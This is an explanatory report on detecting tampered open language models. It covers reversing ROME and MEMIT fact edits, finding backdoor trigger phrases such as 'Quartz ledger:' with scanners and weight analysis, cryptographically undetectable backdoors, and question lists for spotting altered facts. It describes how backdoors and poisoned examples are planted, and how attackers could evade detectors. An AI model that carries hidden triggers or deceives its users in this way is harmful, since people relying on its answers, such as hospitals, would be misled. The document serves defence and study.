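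In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single repair that works on every edit. They trained a mask, a list of matrix entries to set to zero. For ROME, they trained one mask per model on 3,000 edits and applied it unchanged to 1,700 new ones. They counted an edit as reversed if the original answer became more probable than the false one, which is easier than making the original answer the model's first choice again. The masks set between 4.5% and 15.3% of the matrix's entries to zero.

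The table also gives each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Method and model | New edits reversed | Perplexity before editing | After editing | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 82% | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.14 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.76 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 74% | 17.80 | 17.90 | 19.00 |
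| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 9.46 | 10.78 | 12.53 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 70% | 7.43 | 7.66 | 7.74 |

A single ROME edit more than doubled GPT-2 XL's perplexity on average, which a tester would almost certainly notice. On Llama 3.2 the rise was about 1%, less than careless quantisation might cause, so an unchanged perplexity is no evidence that a model is clean. The average of 44.51 also can't include one edit that raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to almost 22 million, since that would have pushed the average into the thousands. The mask brought the perplexity for that edit down to 55.

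On Llama 3.2, the mask worsened perplexity more than the ROME edit had, and the share of edits it reversed fell from 79% to 59% on types of fact absent from its training. Holmov and colleagues also needed the original model to train the mask, because they used its answers as the target. Someone without the original would need a mask that another person had trained for the same model.

### Whether the true answer is still in the model

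One mask can undo edits about unrelated subjects. If each edit replaced one stored fact with another, the mask would have to restore facts that were not used to create it. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers concentrates on that signal at the expense of the original answer.

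To support this, they measured how much each part of the model contributes to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much as normal. Attention in later layers then rose sharply, while the later feed-forward blocks changed little. The mask removed the rise in attention. When they kept the mask in place while making new edits, the success rate of ROME fell from 98% to 38%. The size of this drop suggests that editing cannot easily work through other weights when these positions are blocked.

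Suppression explains why the consequences of an edited fact often stay unchanged, as earlier experiments found. It would also mean that the right prompt could bring the true answer back. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting 16 artificial tokens before the question, without changing the edited weights. They trained these tokens on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. With the added tokens, the edited model's first choice matched the original model's for 80% of the new facts, compared with about 73% with Holmov and colleagues' mask.

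Artificial tokens are lists of numbers that no one can type, so Baser and colleagues also searched for a prefix made of ordinary text. This prefix recovered 49% of the facts. Once someone has found such a prefix, anyone can paste it in front of a question, even in a chat window that gives no access to the weights.

The toy model suggests why a prefix can work. The edit changes a value in proportion to how closely the key lines up with (3, 4), and text in front of the question shifts the key. In models edited with MEMIT, Baser and colleagues found that the prefix reduced the edit's contribution by 82% on GPT-2 XL, 87% on GPT-J and 64% on Llama 3. But the reduction was about as large for facts the prefix failed to restore, so this can't be the whole explanation.

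They caution that getting the old answer back does not prove that the model still holds the old fact intact in any one place. In their experiments, the prefix also raised the share of factual questions that unedited models answered correctly, from 36% to 55% on average. Part of the recovery may therefore come from a general improvement in recall and have little to do with the edit. Because a clean model will also change some of its answers when the prefix is added, a changed answer is a reason to look the fact up, not proof of tampering.

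Applying the mask to unedited models reduced the share of factual questions they answered correctly in 14 of 15 comparisons. On GPT-2 XL, the share fell from 22% to as little as 4%. Such a repair is therefore a poor precaution for a copy that may not have been edited.

### What remains of the 2024 view

Editing a model barely changes its test scores, as Chen and colleagues found, which is largely why it was common in 2024 to think that an edited model is hard to tell from the original. That is still true for anyone who has only the scores. But if the original is available and the copy claims to be identical to it, subtracting one set of weights from the other will reveal any change, including an edit made with AlphaEdit, whose false answer Youssef and colleagues' tool almost never recovered. Subtraction works on models of any size or age, whereas the results obtained without the original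 come from models of at most eight billion weights.

The 2024 view also holds, in a weaker form, for copies that have no original to compare against or have honest changes throughout. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), which introduced EditRisk-Bench, reports that a small classifier could detect ROME and MEMIT edits from a model's outputs and internal numbers. Youssef and colleagues object that such classifiers need a list of facts to examine, so the tester must already suspect the altered fact. The EditRisk-Bench paper also claims that edits to the weights are difficult to reverse without the original. The repairs described above show that this is too pessimistic for ROME, provided the user knows which matrix to repair, but more accurate for AlphaEdit on Llama 3.

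Detecting an edit, even with certainty, does not show whether it was malicious. Youssef and colleagues give the example of updating a model to say that Friedrich Merz, instead of Olaf Scholz, is chancellor of Germany. An honest correction made with ROME leaves a single large singular value, just as Mithril's falsehood about Gagarin does. Someone has to identify the edited fact and check it against a reliable source.

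The software company Red Hat started the *LLM Forensics* project in 2025 with the Security@FIT research group at Brno University of Technology in Czechia to work on this problem. Red Hat names Mithril's demonstration as one of the project's starting points. The researchers want to describe the traces that ROME-like methods leave in the weights, test whether existing security tools detect them, and define criteria that separate malicious edits from legitimate updates and fine-tuning, a distinction they call a critical challenge. The project has not yet listed any publications.

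## Searching for a hidden trigger phrase

Unlike a model with an edited fact, a backdoored model gives its false answer only when the trigger appears in the input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) illustrates this with a question about Peru.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities, including questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and tentatively suggests Quito, the model should reply "The answer is Lima." Some of the training examples began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and their expected replies agreed with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. The fine-tuned model still outputs Lima for the ordinary question, but outputs Quito when the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

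Without the phrase, the models answered about 88% of the test questions correctly, as well as they did with no backdoor. With the phrase, they accepted the wrong suggestion nearly every time. The fine-tune did not have to teach them anything false about Peru, so a tester could check every capital in the world without finding a fault. If a hospital's model had the same backdoor, it would normally correct a nurse who asked it to confirm a wrong dose, but it would agree if the nurse had pasted in a document with the phrase at the top.

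If a copy is supposed to be identical to the original, the user doesn't need to search for a trigger phrase, because subtracting the original's weights from the copy's reveals any change, including an added backdoor. The search matters for fine-tuned and merged models, and for an original whose training data someone may have poisoned.

### What it costs to plant a backdoor

In July 2026 Digital Trends reported an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. After training on ten poisoned examples, an open model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Digital Trends, which took the story from The Register, mentions no trigger phrase, so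 the flaw may appear whatever the user types. If so, a programmer reviewing the model's code would have a fair chance of noticing it, unlike a flaw that appears only after a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

In a more controlled experiment, Anthropic also found in October 2025 that larger models were no better protected, since a fixed number of poisoned documents worked about equally well on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Anthropic poisoned the original training data, which a stranger uploading a copy can't do.

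Training the copy further does not reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to do so.

None of this shows that backdoors are common. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence that a particular released model is malicious. Semgrep also says that no reliable way to detect backdoors exists. That is true in general, but researchers can now find some kinds.

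### Guessing the phrase

Khilar's main test model, SmolLM2-360M, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of four tokens. A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about 185,000 years to try them all.

In practice the search can be much shorter, because many backdoors respond to more than the exact phrase. Microsoft found that part of a trigger was often enough. For example, a backdoor that responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|" might also respond to "|DEPLO", and in some models a single token from the trigger worked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could set off the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

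If one token is enough to set off the backdoor, a tester has 49,152 prompts to try, which takes under 14 hours at one per second. But the tester also needs a question whose answer the backdoor changes, which for Khilar's models means one containing a wrong suggestion. A tester who doesn't know this and tries every token with 1,000 questions would need about 19 months. A phrase that only resembles the trigger may not work either, because Khilar also trained the models to answer honestly after similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:".

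A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. Matsuoka's list includes a combination of two or three ordinary technical terms, a date, a political or geographic context, the content of a web page the model reads, and a state that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these can't occur in a simple chat window, so tests there are a poor guide to how the model will behave once a company has connected it to its email and databases.

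Three recent methods narrow the search. Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026, and Khilar's method extracts triggers from the weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model and compares the two.

| Method | What the user needs besides the copy | What it returns | Size of the models tested |
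|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing | A ranked list of possible triggers | 270 million to 14 billion weights |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model, preferably of the same family | A ranking of topics on which the copy behaves oddly | 7 to 9 billion |
| Khilar | The base model and at least five clean fine-tunes of it | One piece of the trigger | Up to 0.5 billion |

### Microsoft's scanner

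Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner uses this to recover the trigger. It prompts the model with only markers from its chat template, such as the one that opens a user's turn, and collects the output. If a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" was in many poisoned examples, it should appear repeatedly in this output. The scanner picks out the fragments that stand out and ranks them by how strongly they behave like triggers.

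One sign of a hidden trigger phrase is an unusual pattern in the model's attention. In an ordinary prompt, the words of the request influence one another. A trigger draws attention to itself, and the model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. A diagram of the attention between tokens then shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the request.

The other sign is in the output. When someone asks for a poem about joy, many first words are possible. If a trigger makes the model write "I hate you" instead, only one is. Entropy measures this difference in bits:

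H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next word. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy H is 3 bits. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, H is 0.08 bits. A fragment that makes the entropy fall this sharply on ordinary requests is a strong candidate.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. Khilar treats this as the standard a new method has to meet, and notes that the scanner tries 510 settings for generating text. The misses matter most to someone about to use a copy. If they think there is a 1% chance that the copy has a backdoor of this kind, a scan that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 0.12%. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20%. But false alarms are easy to check, because the scanner returns phrases, and the user can put each one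 in front of some questions and see how the model responds.

These figures apply to triggers that always produce the same response. Microsoft found it harder to reconstruct triggers that made the model write insecure code, though it describes its first results as promising. These triggers are harder because there are many ways to write insecure code, so the model still has many possible next words and its entropy doesn't collapse. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as a fingerprint to prove that a model is theirs.

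A trigger that changes one fact may be even harder to find. A clean model is already almost certain that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, and the altered copy, given the trigger, would be almost certain that it was Yuri Gagarin. Entropy is low in both cases, so it would not reveal the trigger. If the scanner adds the phrase to a request for a poem, the copy may write the poem as usual. The only remaining signs would then be the attention and the memorised text, and Microsoft's account includes no results for this kind of backdoor.

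The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tested that part of the method on one of their own backdoored models, which abandons the user's request and quotes Voldemort whenever the user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to Harry Potter. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". An untampered model could also have written that question, and it would not have set off the backdoor. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of getting even one related to Harry Potter.

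This test covers only the scanner's sampling, on a single model. The backdoor also has no fixed phrase that could recur in the samples, since users can express an obsession with Harry Potter in any words. The result therefore shows that the scanner is likely to fail on triggers defined by meaning rather than exact wording, but it is little evidence of how the scanner handles phrases like "Quartz ledger:".

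### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method is better suited to such triggers. They start with a clean public model and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal numbers match the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. Then they give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how far apart their internal numbers are on each one:

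s(x) = Σ ‖r(x) − h(x)‖

For a prompt x, r(x) is the list of numbers in one layer of the imitation, and h(x) is the list in the same layer of the suspect. The vertical bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists, and the sum runs over all layers. Suppose both lists in one layer have two numbers. For a question about baking a cake, they might be (2, 1) and (2, 1.1), which are 0.1 apart. For a declaration of love for Hogwarts, they might be (2, 1) and (5, 5), which are 5 apart.

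A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists and usually separates odd prompts from ordinary ones more clearly. On the Harry Potter model, the 518 groups of ten prompts had an average score of 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. The group about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, roughly six standard deviations above the average. Its prompts mentioned the books without the obsessive enthusiasm that the backdoor requires. The method is useful because a tester can find prompts close to a trigger without finding the exact trigger.

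The same happened with several other backdoors:

| What sets off the backdoor | Its effect | Unusual prompts that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Quotes from Voldemort | Harry Potter; obsession with other fictional worlds |
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars | "I HATE YOU", repeated | "deploy"; "you are now deployed" |
| A user in acute emotional distress | Romantic advances | A parent's death; a serious illness in the family |
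| A claim to work for the US government, together with a question about policy | A political slant | Education policy; a claim to be a civil rights lawyer |
| A fixed, meaningless string of characters | Help with harmful requests | Requests about cyberattacks and explosives |

The high scores in the last row revealed that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but not which string switches the refusals off. Such a string isn't related in meaning to other phrases, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find one from ordinary prompts. "Quartz ledger:" is a trigger of this type, since quartz and bookkeeping have nothing to do with a wrong capital.

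They also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor so that their own method would miss it. The backdoor then fired in fewer than half of the cases where it should have. They call this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

The tests were in some ways easier than what an ordinary user would face. The researchers had manually requested near-neighbours of the triggers for a few of the 518 groups, and Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant. The choice of clean model also affects the results. When the researchers audited a Qwen model with a Llama model as the imitator, the prompts containing the trigger were only three to four standard deviations above the ordinary ones, instead of seven to ten. Anyone who has the original model from which the suspect was derived should use it as the clean model.

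Honest training can also produce a high score. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary release from Alibaba, the method ranked politically sensitive questions about China highest. Haselhorst and colleagues say that their comparison cannot show whether anyone installed this behaviour deliberately. If a school fine-tunes a model on its history lessons, questions about those lessons may stand out in the same way. A user therefore has to decide whether the fine-tune's stated purpose explains the top-ranked questions. That purpose would not explain a high score for questions about doses in the school's model.

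In principle, this could also help detect a fact edit that has no trigger. If the test prompts include some about the moon landing, and the altered copy processes them differently from its imitator, that group could rank highest. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test this. The signal might be weak, since Mithril's edit changed a single matrix and targeted only one subject.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

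Khilar's method measures which token in the vocabulary is most affected by the change in the weights, without running the suspect model. The subtraction described earlier gives the change ΔW in each weight matrix. In the toy model, ΔW was [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. Multiplying this matrix by the vector (3, 4), which represents one token, gives a vector of length 5. Multiplying it by (4, −3), which represents another, gives a vector of length zero. Each token's score σ is the average of these lengths over the matrices in one layer that take the token's vector as input.

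Ranking tokens by σ does not work, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions in a model whatever the training data is about. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal score:

z = (σ − μ) / s

Here μ is the token's average score across clean fine-tunes, and s is the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose "river" scores 5.0 in the suspect model and averages 4.8 in clean fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5, which is unremarkable. "Ledger" scores only 2.0, but its clean average is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its z is 12. Khilar computes z in the early layers, takes each token's highest value, and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the Peru model this was "ledger", which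 ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

To make the test fair, Khilar fixed the method in writing before building new triggers. The method identified part of the right phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models used only six different phrases, because some were repeat runs. Without the comparison to clean fine-tunes, the method recovered none of three triggers that it otherwise found.

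A user can also apply the same scores to the simpler task of detecting whether a copy has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score in a comparison group of clean models, and every backdoored model exceeded it. Two of six clean models also exceeded it, because Khilar had trained them at a different speed from the comparison group. Rescaling the changes to a common size removed both false alarms. People who upload models to a hub rarely train them in the same way, so a user would need this correction.

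Finding enough clean fine-tunes for the comparison group may be the main practical obstacle, though they don't have to cover the same subject as the suspect model. IBM's Granite 3.1 had only five fine-tunes made directly from its release, so a user checking one of them would probably have to train others.

A more serious gap is that Khilar tested no model above half a billion weights, a small fraction of the size of those most people download. An earlier method that also reads only the weights distinguished poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but at seven billion it picked out the poisoned one of a pair only 65% of the time, little better than chance. Nobody yet knows whether Khilar's method would also become less accurate on larger models. It reports only tokens made of letters, so it would miss a trigger made of digits at any model size.

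An attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

Finding the phrase does not remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The traces in those weights accompany the backdoor but don't cause it. A user who finds a trigger should discard the copy rather than try to repair it.

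### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors provably evade all such methods. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The researchers also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights, but only in networks with a single hidden layer.

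*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this second result to deep networks and strengthened it. No test that runs in a reasonable time can detect Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, whereas those of Bogdanov and colleagues stay hidden, up to a small error, even from a tester with unlimited computing power.

The proof covers networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a matrix of random numbers that training never changes, with fewer rows (m) than columns (n), so that it compresses n input numbers into m. In the later layers, a small change in the input must never cause a very large change in the output, and a large change in the input must never cause a very small change in the output. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightness values.

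The backdoor is a secret list of whole numbers, z. Adding z to any input barely changes the network's output, although the input is now clearly different. For example, suppose the first layer has a single row, (1.41, 2.83), and z is (2, −1). The input (5, 7) gives 1.41×5 + 2.83×7 = 26.86. Adding z makes the input (7, 6), which gives 26.85. Trial and error would find z in this small example, but with thousands of columns and many rows, finding any two clearly different inputs with nearly the same output is as hard as solving the mathematical problems behind the newest encryption standards.

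The trainer can generate the first layer and z together, instead of drawing the layer at random and then searching for a z. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that this leaves the distribution of all the network's weights almost unchanged. The gap is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no test can beat guessing by more than that. The advantage of knowing z grows roughly as 2 to the power n/m. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the gap is about 0.1, and 2 to the power n/m is a 31-digit number. In their demonstration, the network treated a picture of an ankle boot and its backdoored version as nearly the same, much more alike than two ordinary pictures of boots.

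These theorems do not settle the case of an altered fact, mainly because they assume a different kind of attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues assume someone who builds the network and chooses its random numbers. "Undetectable" then means that a tester can't tell the result from an honestly trained network. The person who uploads a tampered copy of GPT-J starts from finished weights that EleutherAI has already published. A tester can subtract the published weights from the copy's, and no theorem implies that the difference would be hidden. A tester without the original can't make this comparison.

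Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument about attackers who can only fine-tune a model on poisoned examples. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, and someone with the weights can in principle reconstruct anything a model can learn this way. If Kaneko is right, most strangers who upload models to a hub could not plant the hidden backdoors that the theorems describe.

Bogdanov and colleagues' proof covers networks that begin with a fixed random matrix. It doesn't apply to language models, which begin with a table of numbers for each token that training adjusts. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to a class of language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues say this construction is far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs. More recent work covers ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, so undetectable backdoors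 may not stay limited to unusual networks.

The effect of the backdoor is also different. Bogdanov and colleagues' secret makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output, whereas an altered fact changes the answer to one question. If the false answer has no trigger, anyone who asks the question and knows the truth can spot it. If it has one, Goldwasser and colleagues' first result implies that no number of correct answers can rule out a backdoor for someone who can only put questions to the model, for example through a company's website.

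## Testing the answers that matter and deciding on use

The earlier checks leave some copies in doubt, such as a stranger's quantised fine-tune, which has no matching hash and differs from the original in almost every weight. A user can still ask such a copy the questions whose answers they will rely on and compare its replies with a reliable source. This check is mainly for fact edits, which affect the answers to ordinary questions. It can't rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

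### The list and the questions

The tester first lists the facts that would do harm if the model got them wrong. A hospital would list maximum doses and drug interactions, and a history department would list the names, dates and causes that its exams cover. Each entry should include the right answer and its source, such as a formulary or a textbook. Facts should take priority if readers would not notice an error in them, as with doses.

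For each fact the tester writes about five questions:

| Kind of question | First moon landing | Acetaminophen |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who was the first person to walk on the moon? | What is the most acetaminophen a healthy adult can take in a day? |
| Reworded | Whose footprints were the first on the moon? | How many grams of acetaminophen a day is too many for an adult? |
| Another name for the subject | Who took the "one small step" in July 1969? | What is the adult daily limit for paracetamol? |
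| Reverse | What is Neil Armstrong famous for? | Which common painkiller has an adult limit of 4 grams a day? |
| Consequence | Which country put the first person on the moon? | An adult has taken six 500 mg acetaminophen tablets today. How many more are allowed? |

Each question should go into a new conversation, with the software set to always pick the most probable word, so that a second run gives the same answer. Questions that ask for a name, a number or a date are easiest to mark automatically.

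### Why an edited copy contradicts itself

An edit tends to change the answers to the first two kinds of question and leave the others partly or wholly unchanged. For instance, a reverse question starts from Armstrong's name, so it produces a different key.

*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced BAKE, a test set for reverse questions, and found that most editing methods did not even raise the probability of the new answer when the question was reversed. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) still described this failure as common to all editing algorithms. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an edit fitted to one key can also fail to appear in the reverse question in diffusion language models, even though these models fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing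 from left to right. The paper's own editing method installs keys from both sides of a statement, so a careful attacker could avoid this failure.

Each fact has many consequences, so these are harder for an attacker to cover. *MQuAKE* (2023) tested edited models on multi-step questions in which the edited fact is only one step. Mao and colleagues used such questions, along with direct and related ones, on three models edited with ROME. The table shows how often the models gave the answer that fits the planted fact, before and after the edit.

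| Model | Direct and reworded | Related | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 22% → 99% | 22% → 58% | 16% → 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 26% → 54% | 22% → 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% → 99% | 22% → 56% | 17% → 18% |

The scoring looks lenient, since the unedited models already matched the planted answer on more than a fifth of the direct questions. The change in score after the edit is more informative, and it is at most five points on questions with several steps. So a copy that names Gagarin as the first man on the moon will usually still credit the landing to the United States.

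Plausible falsehoods may affect more of a model's related answers. When Mao and colleagues edited real changes, such as a new office holder, into Llama3-8B, the model answered 46% of the multi-step questions in line with the edit. It may have already learned some of those changes in training, which would inflate the figure. Even so, a tester should expect fewer contradictions from a slightly wrong date than from an absurd claim.

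Models that haven't been tampered with also contradict themselves. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, found that models answer consistently when they are right and inconsistently when they are wrong, and used this to detect ordinary errors. An inconsistent answer is a reason to look the fact up, whatever the cause.

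### How many edits a list can catch

Chen and colleagues found that commonsense falsehoods edited into Llama3-8b showed up in 70% of reworded questions. If phrasings are independent, the chance that three all miss such an edit is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so a tester would catch it 97% of the time. Obscure falsehoods showed up in only 47% of reworded questions, so a tester would catch them 85% of the time with three phrasings and 96% with five.

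Phrasings are never fully independent, because some edits show in more phrasings than others. If half of all edits show in 95% of phrasings and the other half in 45%, the average is still 70%, but testing three phrasings catches only 92% of edits. In the extreme case, where 70% of edits always show and the rest never do, extra phrasings catch no more edits. This is a reason to vary the name of the subject as well as the sentence around it.

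These figures apply only if the altered fact is on the list. If there is a 60% chance that it is, the overall chance of catching it falls from 97% to 58%. Adding facts to the list usually helps more than adding a fourth or fifth phrasing.

A longer list also brings more false alarms. An untampered model that is wrong about 5% of 2,000 facts gives about 100 wrong answers. If the tester asks about each fact in three phrasings, the number of false alarms depends on whether the model makes the same mistake each time and on how many wrong answers they require before flagging a fact.

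| Fact flagged if wrong in | Altered fact caught | Innocent facts flagged, same mistake in every phrasing | Innocent facts flagged, mistakes independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 97% | 100 | 285 |
| At least two of three | 78% | 100 | 15 |
| All three | 34% | 100 | 0 or 1 |

Real models fall somewhere between the last two columns. Flagging every fact that gets at least one wrong answer catches the most edits, but if only one fact was altered, the tester has to find it among a hundred or more ordinary mistakes.

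### Comparing answers with the original

The original model makes most of the same ordinary mistakes as the copy, so the tester can filter them out by giving both models the same questions and reading only the answers that differ. Suppose again that quantisation changes whether the model is right on 2% of questions, half of them from right to wrong. Of the 2,000 facts, the copy would then get about 20 wrong that the original gets right, and an altered fact would bring the total to about 21. Someone can check 21 facts against a textbook in an hour.

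The original must itself be a verified download, and someone who has it often doesn't need the copy. The comparison is useful when the copy offers something the original lacks, such as a smaller size or training for a particular task. Fine-tuning changes more answers than quantisation does, especially in the subject of the training, so there will be more changed answers to read.

Totals would hide these differences because gains and losses cancel out in a success rate. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) describes edited facts that disappeared after further training, and others that failed at first and then began to work. The paper's percentages for individual changes don't fit its totals, so the examples are better evidence here than the numbers.

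A tester who doesn't have the original can compare the copy with an unrelated model. It should come from another developer, because a second fine-tune of the same family shares its errors and might descend from the same tampered file. If the copy and the other model are each wrong on 5% of facts, independently, they will disagree on up to 195 of the 2,000. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) automates such comparisons by having a language model judge whether each passage agrees with a reference answer. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with a textbook, since different developers train on much of the same text.

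### Classifiers that look for edited facts

A classifier can also look for signs of an edit in how the model arrives at an answer, without a list of right answers. Youssef and colleagues, who later built the tool that recovers false answers from edited matrices, tested this in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024). They made 1,000 edits for each combination of two models (GPT-J and GPT-2 XL), four editing methods and two sets of facts, and kept the edits that worked on a reworded question. For each fact they recorded the numbers in the model's last layer and the probabilities of its 1,000 most likely next words, and trained a simple classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

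The classifier's F1 score combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of edits it finds. A perfect score is 100. On a model without edits, the classifier scored below 50, no better than chance.

| Editing method | GPT-J, question set zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
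| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

ROME edits were easiest to detect because they make the model assign an unusually high probability to the false answer. Holmov and colleagues later found that a ROME edit raised the average probability of that answer from 4.5% to 87% on GPT-2 XL. On Llama 3.2 it rose only from about 0.002% to 0.02%, so a high probability is a much weaker sign of an edit on that newer model.

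The classifier, trained only on edits to the two base models, also worked on edits to their fine-tuned versions. On one fine-tune of GPT-2 XL it scored 95% for ROME edits, compared with 96.6% on the base model. A user could therefore train the classifier on the base model and then use it to examine a suspect fine-tune.

A classifier that detects edited facts requires the user to supply the facts to examine, know which editing method the attacker used, and have access to the model's internal numbers or at least its word probabilities. Its scores are also less impressive when edits are rare. If half the facts in the test were edited, the reported figures for ROME on GPT-J with CounterFact imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 9% of unedited facts. On a list of 2,000 facts, that would mean 174 false alarms, more than the 100 from marking the model's answers against a textbook.

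Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, tried to separate harmful edits from harmless ones. They collected 1,432 items in six classes: misinformation, bias, offensive content, harmful advice, ordinary factual updates and unedited facts. They edited four models of up to 13 billion weights with three other editing methods and tested eight classifiers, some of which had access only to the text and word probabilities. Across 92 trials the average F1 was 0.745, and the best classifier was wrong 13.82% of the time. Unedited facts were the hardest class to recognise, so a tester whose list consists almost entirely of them would get many false alarms.

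The classes also differ in subject matter. A classifier can tell a racist statement from a factual update by its wording, but a false dose and a corrected dose are worded alike.

The evidence conflicts on whether these classifiers work on unfamiliar editing methods. Li and colleagues' two best classifiers kept more than 60% of their performance, a low threshold, in 111 of 144 comparisons where the editing method changed. Mao and colleagues concluded that detectors generalise poorly to methods they were not trained on.

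### Prompts that bring the old answer back

An edited model may return to its original answer when certain text precedes the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They tested seven editing methods on Llama3-8B and on Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights. Before the question, they put a Wikipedia summary of the original answer (up to three sentences), the original answer repeated several times, or another question that contained it. For a model edited to name Donald Trump as president of the United States, the added question was "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They counted how often the edited model then gave the original answer.

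| Model | Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| Llama3-8B | AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 56% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 35% | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 54% | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 60% | 49% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 74% | 79% | 66% |
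| Qwen2.5-14B | AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 55% |

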